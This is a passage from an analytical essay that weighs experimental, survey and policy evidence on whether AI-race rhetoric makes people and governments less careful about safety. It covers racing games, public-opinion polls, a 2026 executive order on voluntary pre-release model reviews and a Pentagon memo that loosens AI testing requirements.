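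The remaining findings are exploratory: the two researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. These findings need more caution, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. The best-supported finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, with a p-value of about 0.002, so a link this strong would rarely appear by chance. If a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the chance would be about 65 per cent after the rival chose Unsafe.

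Even this result depends somewhat on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline. With that type, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method may understate copying, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe moves also raise their pair's baseline.

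The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one full regression, each step of lead made an Unsafe choice less likely, with a coefficient of −0.296 and a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 43 per cent chance when one step ahead. The effect is smaller and not significant in the same regression without the player's first-round choice. The −0.296 estimate also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe, and it changes sign if the player has just chosen Unsafe.

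The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* therefore rests on the weaker of the paper's two main findings. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), confirms the ranking, but it is not an independent check because both original researchers also worked on it. In a computer model trained to predict players' choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 per cent. But the model's accuracy was only 54 per cent when Safe and Unsafe counted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so most of what made people choose one or the other remains unexplained.

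Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players who fell behind took risks out of fear. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a player who expects to lose has no reason to choose Safe, because Unsafe pays more in every round and only winners and tied players can suffer a setback. In a real AI race, by contrast, a company in second place could still cause an accident.

### Why copying might persist

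To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies. Some players always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. The rest copy their rival's last move, some starting with Safe and others with Unsafe. Players tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more, and occasionally switch strategies at random.

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the always-Unsafe players take over. At 60 per cent, the most successful players are copiers who start Unsafe, and at 90 per cent they are copiers who start Safe. A copier who starts Safe against an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and so escapes the setback, which is an advantage when winning is risky enough.

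At the main settings of Pham and colleagues' simulation, simulated players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. Real players' choices were much less extreme and did not shift sharply away from Unsafe at 90 per cent risk. The simulation fits the data better when simulated players respond only weakly to earnings and switch strategies at random more often. It shows how copying could sustain risky behaviour, but it is not strong evidence of why real players copied.

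If people do respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, a leader might get the same response by persuading them that the rival is reckless. The experiment did not test this, because players saw what their rival had done. It also did not vary what players were told about the race. All of them read that they were "competing for technological supremacy", and the instructions never mentioned AI. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe choices paid more, so they might have been common even without a rival.

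The stakes were also very different from those in AI. A setback cost the player a few pounds and harmed nobody else, but the worst AI accidents would harm people who had no part in the race. Losing to the rival was no worse than losing to anyone else, so the game had little of the enmity that increases risk in the theoretical models. The players were members of the public, whereas officials and developers have colleagues, laws and reputations to consider.

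### Contests, patent races and weapons

Experiments on contests provide more support for the idea that people gamble when they are losing. Reviewing this research, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules, people's sex and whether they won or lost earlier contests. *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, by Embrey, Seel and Reiss, studies the problem through managers who must decide when to stop. A manager whose pay depends only on coming first loses nothing by finishing last instead of second, so even a gamble that loses money on average can be worth taking. This is a reason to care whether leaders say that "whoever wins AI wins", which leaves nothing for the runner-up, or describe several races, as Tharman does, which leave something.

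In patent races, players choose how much to invest rather than how careful to be. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo tested a well-known economic model in which competitors invest in stages and respond to the gap between them. Tied players did invest more as they neared the end, but investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the closeness of the race may not have been the reason. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. At least in this experiment, players did not give up as readily as the theory predicts, which counts against the hope that firm talk will discourage China from competing.

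Players in these games partly choose their own position, since those who take more risks or invest more get ahead. This makes it hard to tell whether being behind changes behaviour or certain kinds of people end up behind. Kassab and Xie vary where players start in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), and it would be useful to do the same in the AI game. If chance decided who started a step behind, a difference in early choices would be good evidence that position affected behaviour.

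Other experiments let players attack each other. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), two players earn money over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons. The one with more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's future earnings and ability to strike back. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, and a balance of power helped to keep the peace. Trade made attacks less likely but did not necessarily prevent costly arms races. Fudenberg and Koh argue that openness helps rivals hold back, but they address a different danger, that a developer who can't see a rival's progress may miss the moment to respond. In the weapons game, secrecy leaves players unsure whether they have more weapons than their rival.

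### Role-played AI strategy games

Strategy games give players far more choices, including spying, negotiation and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, all working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn represents two years. Teams choose policies and research projects, in secret if they like, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

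When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. No team delayed releasing transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier in the game, and this often led to better outcomes. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually broke it.

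Many of the players knew a lot about AI, which is the game's main advantage over an experiment with the general public. At least 39 sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. In at least ten, more than half the players already worked in those fields. Understanding the dangers evidently did not make them stop at the end of the game.

But role-players who release a dangerous system may do so because they think AI companies are reckless, not because they would do the same in real life. The sessions are therefore evidence of what informed people expect companies and governments to do, as well as of how people behave under pressure.

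The design also makes a race likely. Teams have victory conditions, technology advances quickly, and companies pull ahead unless governments act early. Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the lessons, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories in particular directions. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. An earlier account, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), lists raising awareness among the purposes of such games, which is reasonable for teaching but not for a neutral test. In their recommendations, Gruetzemacher and colleagues quote Putin's line about the ruler of the world and add that such stakes make it hard to rule out extreme measures.

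The attacks by teams in second place deserve more weight than the races alone would justify, because a more controlled experiment had similar results. In Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), one player represented a rising power and another a declining one, which could accept an offer or fight before its chances got worse. Players fought fewer of these preventive wars when the coming shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when they could communicate. A leader who says AI will give the winner a decisive advantage is telling the rival to expect a very large shift. If the rival believes this, the danger may be an attack as well as careless development.

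### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies shows whether calling something a race changes what people do in it. A simple experiment could test this by having people play Fernández Domingos and Han's game with the same choices, payments and risks, but with randomly assigned instructions. One version would describe a race for technological supremacy against a rival, and the other would describe two companies developing a technology, with a bonus for the one that completed more steps.

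The first round would give the cleanest result, because no player would have seen a rival's move yet. Later rounds would show whether an initial difference grows or fades as players copy each other. The experimenters could also ask players what they expect their rival to do, and show the race wording to only one member of some pairs. This would help separate two effects a speech might have, which are making people want to win and making them expect the other side to be careless. Another version could make a setback cost a bystander money, to see whether race wording makes people more willing to put others at risk.

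The experiment would need more players than the original. Judging by how much players' choices varied in Fernández Domingos and Han's data, about 360 people per wording would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, though it would take somewhat more because partners influence each other. About 90 per wording would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. At a few pounds a player, the experiment would be cheap.

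No version with human players appears to have been published. The nearest attempt used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pham and colleagues gave it the same rules in eight different stories, and its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero, in a story about technology, to about a third. But the model could not reliably track the game. When tested on the new state of the race after a move, it was right only 12.5 per cent of the time. The differences between the stories also disappeared when the researchers swapped the two letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe.

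Testing a more capable model would not establish how race language affects people either. In the same paper, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds, while the averages for different language models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. The evidence has to come from people, and so far it comes mostly from surveys, which vary the message but don't make anyone face the consequences of acting on it.

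## What race messages do to public opinion

Only one large survey experiment appears to have tested arguments about an AI race on the public. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, so few participants had much experience of AI to compare with what they read.

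### An arms race in every version

Everyone read a short news item. It began with the statement that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. What came next depended on chance:

- One group read nothing more.
- A second read a nationalist message, in which military and technology leaders wanted much more money for AI to keep the country ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
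- A third read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk then named competition for AI superiority as the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The fourth read the same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

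People then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
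|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. That can't mean percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only three points and the share who disagreed rose by six. On their scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the average among people who gave an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or about 31 per cent, so the 27 per cent is probably a similar proportional change. The wording in their summary, that the message "slightly decreases" support, describes the effect better.

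Even this small effect may be partly luck. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.02, but testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect, there would still be about a one in ten chance of at least one result this strong. Another reason for doubt is that the common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, word for word, yet its readers were as keen on military AI as people who read no message. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, in which case the effect depends on a single quotation.

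The nationalist message seems to have had very little effect, and the small change was the opposite of what its supporters would want. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise of four or five percentage points in support for investment, but not a large one.

The experiment can't show whether race talk itself has an effect, because the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, and the statement about investment reminded everyone of the danger of falling behind China. Zhang and Dafoe compared race talk plus an argument with race talk alone. If the words "arms race" had raised support for military AI by ten points, they would have done so in all four groups, and the differences between the groups would be the same. To measure the effect of race talk, researchers would need a group that read about AI without any mention of a race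 or China.

People also did not treat arming and cooperating as opposites. Their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, among those who had read the warning about war, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. In the main text, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing op-eds or videos explaining that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

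### Asking the same people twice

Two polls come closer to testing the effect of mentioning a rival, because the pollsters asked people about a policy with and without one. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit focused on technology and national security. At first, 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Axios headlined its article *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the published results refer only to other nations.

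America's New Majority Project found a shift of the same size in an undated poll. The share of Americans who preferred policies that allowed rapid AI development rose from 19 to 33 per cent after they considered the threat that China might become the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent but remained higher. In its summary's advice on using the data, the project writes that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions".

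These shifts are much larger than any in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, but they are weaker evidence of persuasion. Neither poll had a comparison group that answered the second question without hearing about a rival. People asked nearly the same question twice may guess that the pollster expects a different answer. Gallup's second question also described a different situation, so someone who opposes autonomous weapons but would want them if an enemy had them could answer the two questions differently without changing their mind.

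Still, people with conditional views are the ones a leader could persuade, by convincing them that the condition holds. The polls also fit the suspicion about Zhang and Dafoe's shared opening. Opinion shifted when a rival was first mentioned but barely changed when people who already had the rival in mind heard more arguments. This is only a plausible reading, because the questions covered different policies and the surveys were years apart.

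Newer experiments don't settle the matter. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which participants estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate, about half of them after being randomly given a scenario in which China achieves an AI breakthrough. But it had only 42 participants, all from a chat channel for readers of LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk, so their reactions reveal very little about the public's.

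No one appears to have published an experiment testing race messages in China, although Zhang and Dafoe hoped to survey people there. Two recent international surveys cover related subjects, but neither tested whether talk of a race changes people's views. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, among seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about their support for various military uses of AI.

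### How important is it to lead?

Polls give very different impressions of how much Americans want to win an AI race. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports as its main result that 72 per cent chose 6 or higher, though 6 is only just above the middle of the scale. If "crucial" means at least 8, the figure is 56 per cent, and 37 per cent chose 10.

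RAND treated the answers as a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That conclusion goes beyond what the survey question asked. A person could give leadership a 9 because they hope it will bring good jobs, without believing that there is a finish line or that coming second would be ruinous.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), published in June, reported a much lower figure. In its survey of 3,488 adults, only 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34 per cent among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Another 34 per cent of all adults called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 per cent. That is almost the same as the 79 per cent who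 told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. So most of the apparent gap between the two polls comes from whether "somewhat important" answers are included.

Pollsters also get different answers about who is ahead. Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. The same month, the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) described an international poll by the consultancy Public First. Futurism reported that 51 per cent of Americans in that poll thought their own country was leading and 24 per cent thought China was. Part of the difference may come from the answer choices. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equal, which 18 per cent did, while Public First's published figures leave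 no room for such an answer. But even if all of that 18 per cent had chosen the United States, China would still have led in Pew's poll.

### What people would give up to stay ahead

Survey respondents can agree that both leadership and safety are important without giving anything up. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of Americans wanted their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. At least 59 per cent must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules. These answers are consistent, because a country can follow safety rules and still lead.

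The harder questions make people choose, and then the result depends heavily on what each choice involves.

| Poll | Date | What people weighed against speed or lighter rules | Chose caution | Chose speed or lighter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, Public First | May 2024 | Responsible development, even if China takes the lead | 35% | 43% |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | June 2024 | Using America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI | 50% | 23% |
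| Vigers and Lall, Gallup | April–May 2025 | Safety rules, even if development is slower | 80% | 9% |
| Napolitan News Service, RMG Research | March 2026 | Strict rules that might let China take the lead | 43% | 33% |

The first two polls came out within about two months of each other and had opposite results. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports the Public First poll, in which people who chose responsible development had to accept "letting other countries like China take the lead". The other option was to develop AI rapidly so that America had the world's most powerful systems, and it mentioned no danger. More people chose rapid development, though more than a fifth did not know.

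The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, framed the choice differently when it polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about China had good reason to choose it. In Public First's version, by contrast, caution strengthened China. The institute's director said that people overwhelmingly wanted a middle path between stopping AI and leaving the industry alone when they were offered one. That may well be true, but a moderate choice will usually look attractive next to an extreme one.

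The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters prefer required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, pairing most policies with the strongest objection to them and wording several questions in more than one way. Testing several wordings is a good way to find out how much a result depends on the question, but the sponsor can still influence the results because it decides which objection is the strongest.

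In March 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the ...". Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 43 per cent chose limited regulation and 33 per cent chose strict regulations. This question presented China's lead as a possibility, whereas Public First's presented it as a definite part of the trade-off. That difference in wording could explain some of the difference between the two polls' results, but so could the two years between them.

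*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority supported stricter rules even when they might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them favored it than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

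The recent polls make it fairly likely that more Americans would accept some risk to the country's lead than would give up safety rules to protect it. The size of the first group is much less certain. Trade-off questions assume that safety rules would help China, a point that supporters and opponents of the rules dispute. Someone who thinks good rules would help American companies can't answer these questions accurately. People also know that their answers won't affect the country's lead, so even the harder questions are a weak guide to what they would accept in practice.

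Another kind of poll compares the popularity of different goals without asking people to choose between them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor, reports one in which guardrails and copyright were more popular than leading China in technology. The poll was done for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members want protection from AI companies. The results do not show which goal people would give up, because someone can like one policy more than another and still want both.

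### Familiarity with AI and fear of China

RAND also asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were nearly the same as for American leadership, with 72 per cent choosing 6 or higher. People who rated themselves as more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars placed more value on American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were not significantly more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

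RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their worries about Chinese leadership come from a broader view of China. Pew's figures are consistent with this: 36 per cent of chatbot users thought China was ahead, the same share as among people who don't use chatbots. Some of the comments that Public First collected also fit. One Republican man in his late forties or early fifties explained his choice of speed with "Don't want China ahead in anything", which is a view about China more than about AI.

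If RAND is right, the usual race message appeals to two different attitudes. When leaders talk about the prize, they appeal to people's hopes for AI, which could change as people use it more. Talk of China draws on existing hostility, which experience with AI may not reduce. In the formal models, this hostility is what makes competitors careless.

The evidence for RAND's explanation is only a correlation, though. Enthusiasm for technology, rather than familiarity with AI, could lead people both to try AI and to want their country to be good at it. People also rated their own familiarity, and confident people may give high ratings to everything. Greater familiarity does not necessarily make people more optimistic, either. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the share of adults who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 per cent in a year, while optimism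 about its effects on jobs and the economy declined.

### Do leaders follow the public?

Leaders who say that America must stay ahead in AI are expressing a widely held view. But public opinion does not explain why they so often cite the race as a reason for lighter regulation. Less than three months after Gallup found 80 per cent support for keeping safety rules, including 79 per cent among Republicans, the AI Action Plan proposed removing federal regulations that slow AI down. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and the plan contained some safety measures, so the poll and the plan do not directly contradict each other. Still, an administration that followed its own voters would probably have given safety more prominence.

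The evidence that leaders shape opinion is weak too. The party gap in Pew's survey is consistent with Republicans having listened to Trump, but Democrats such as Schumer and Kelly also talk about a race. Opinion differs more by age than by party. Leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Republicans may be older on average, so age could explain some of the party gap.

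Americans also thought highly of China's abilities before the best-known American speeches. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. In the group asked about China, 53 per cent rated its research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of the other group said the same of America's. Zhang and Dafoe thought news stories about China catching up might be responsible. Earlier race talk could therefore have played a part, but DeepSeek and the Action Plan came later and could not have. People also don't reliably believe the leader they voted for. When Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot", he contradicted what most Republicans with an opinion had told Pew in June.

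Politicians may instead be talking mainly to one another. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal would get it done. Sputnik also alarmed politicians and journalists more than it alarmed the public. If race talk works this way today, it could influence a law without changing many voters' minds. The public's preference for safety rules would then matter only if voters punished politicians who ignored it. The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI guardrails and copyright a "vote-moving issue", but it has an interest in politicians believing that.

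## Decisions in which the race argument met a safety rule

If race talk changes policy by persuading officials rather than voters, the effect should appear in officials' decisions. An official persuaded by the argument should change position soon after hearing it and apply the same reasoning to similar decisions later. An official who uses it to justify a choice already made will probably apply it selectively.

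### The order Trump would not sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of executives from the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

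The order was a response to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and shared only with selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent meeting that month at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve warned Wall Street chief executives about the model.

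The rule at stake was modest. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that most of the leaked draft told government agencies to protect their own computers. One section invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses that hackers might exploit. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, would lead in setting the threshold for a model to qualify. Companies could decline, and a clause ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. Several companies already let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their models. When the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a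 sharp change from putting speed first to beat China.

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, Politico, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last day. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, but officials briefed him on the order that week and believed he would support it. He began to raise concerns on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the officials, and one of them said the call "derailed it".

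The race with China was only one of Sacks's arguments. He told Trump that reviews would slow innovation and harm the country in the race, but also that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. *Silicon override* (2026), a syndicated account from The Washington Post, reports two more objections, that reviews could delay small updates to existing models and that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who had drafted the order answered that minor updates would not be delayed and that the order would not bind future administrations. The second answer did not address Sacks's fear that a later president would go further.

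Other officials argued that without the review, China could exploit the new models to attack the United States. On Tuesday of that week, Vice President Vance had told reporters that Trump wanted to win the AI race against every other country and that the administration also wanted to protect people. Both sides in the White House therefore framed AI as a race, but they disagreed about what that implied for this order.

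Reports conflict on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced AI, influenced Trump's decision to postpone signing the order. The Post reported that their calls helped persuade him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reports Musk's reply that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's call came after the decision. One of the Post's own sources partly supports them, placing both calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters about the postponement that morning. If that source is right, the calls could have persuaded Trump to keep the order on hold, but not to stop the signing.

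Several other factors affected the decision. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because leading chief executives, invited at short notice, could not come. Companies had been asking for a 14-day review instead of a 90-day one. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agencies were also fighting over who would run the review. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its role in testing, the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, and Bessent's Treasury had led much of the response to Mythos.

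There was also pressure in the other direction. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured the voluntary system. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. A day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing.

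Sacks also had money at stake. Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among his investments. During his time at the White House, critics complained that his ethics paperwork gave him "carte blanche" to shape policy while keeping hundreds of technology investments, Michigan Public (2025) reported. These investments do not show that he was insincere, since people often invest in what they believe in.

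The timing makes it very likely that Sacks's call mattered. The White House had already sent out invitations and told the companies what was in the order, which it probably would not have done if it had expected Trump to refuse. Which of Sacks's arguments worked is less clear. Trump's public explanation matches the argument about China, but that argument also sounded best in public. The accounts of the call come from anonymous officials, some of whom had just lost the argument and had reason to blame an outsider. Politico and the Post may have relied on the same person, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

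### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, with reviving it alongside Bessent and the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only get more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive meeting by phone. By WIRED's account, Trump approved the order because he felt that enough of the industry supported a 30-day review.

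*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found that the May draft and the signed order were nearly identical apart from the length of the review. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks obtained the shorter review and pushed for language forbidding compulsory licences. The May draft already contained that language, so the visible concession was the 60 days cut from the review. Even the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the remaining 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public might have to wait longer.

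America's lead over China cannot have changed much in those twelve days. If Trump had believed that any review would endanger it, he would presumably have refused again. More likely, he objected to the length of the review, or to signing something that powerful people in the industry opposed. The race argument may therefore have delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review by up to 60 days. Its effect may have been smaller, because companies also had commercial reasons to want a shorter review and had asked for one before Sacks called.

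Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order but accepted that the 90 days were a real disadvantage, since a company that took part would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted that the testing centre had enough staff to examine every model in the queue. Holding a model back for three months would lose the company sales but would not necessarily shrink America's lead, even if that lead is only a few months. Research on the next model can continue during a review, and releases also help competitors, as OpenAI's o1 did.

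The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review, and a White House official told Semafor that they finished on schedule (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August officials presented it to the companies but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the contents from accounts by people who knew about the meeting. The review covers closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days when it is nearly ready for release. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt. Some people thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would prefer models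 with the government's approval.

By then the administration had shown that it would slow down an American company when it was worried enough. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the administration effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. That was a far heavier restriction than the voluntary review Trump had rejected, and it applied to one of the companies keeping America ahead. The administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so hostility may have made the decision easier. Either way, the administration gave the lead over China less weight in June than in May.

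### The Pentagon's memo on speed

Hegseth's order is a different kind of case, because he both made the race argument and had the authority to act on it. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued the order on 9 January as a six-page memo on AI strategy. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wanted an "AI-first" force. He called the contest an arms race and said the United States was ahead, but he never mentioned China in the memo, only "adversaries" and "the enemy".

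In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. People usually read the word in the AI researchers' sense. However, the sentence ends a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, so he could have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. The memo's practical instructions are better evidence of how much risk he was willing to take.

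Those instructions loosened several checks. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wanted to eliminate included obstacles in testing and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. In a speech three days later, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

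Hegseth's memo also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), warned contractors that this could conflict with their safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies. Although the memo is full of race language, Hegseth did not base this requirement, one of its most important decisions about safety, on the race. He put it under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with realism, next to a ban on models with ideological "tuning". He would probably have wanted unrestricted models even without a rival close behind.

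In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on how the Pentagon was building AI. It surveyed officials responsible for ten weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches people about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

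The GAO's survey can't show that the memo caused these results. The principles date from 2021 and were never binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and there is no similar survey from before January to compare it with. The staffing figure is from February, only a month after the memo, so most of the shortage must have existed already. But the memo makes the shortage less likely to end, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the posts.

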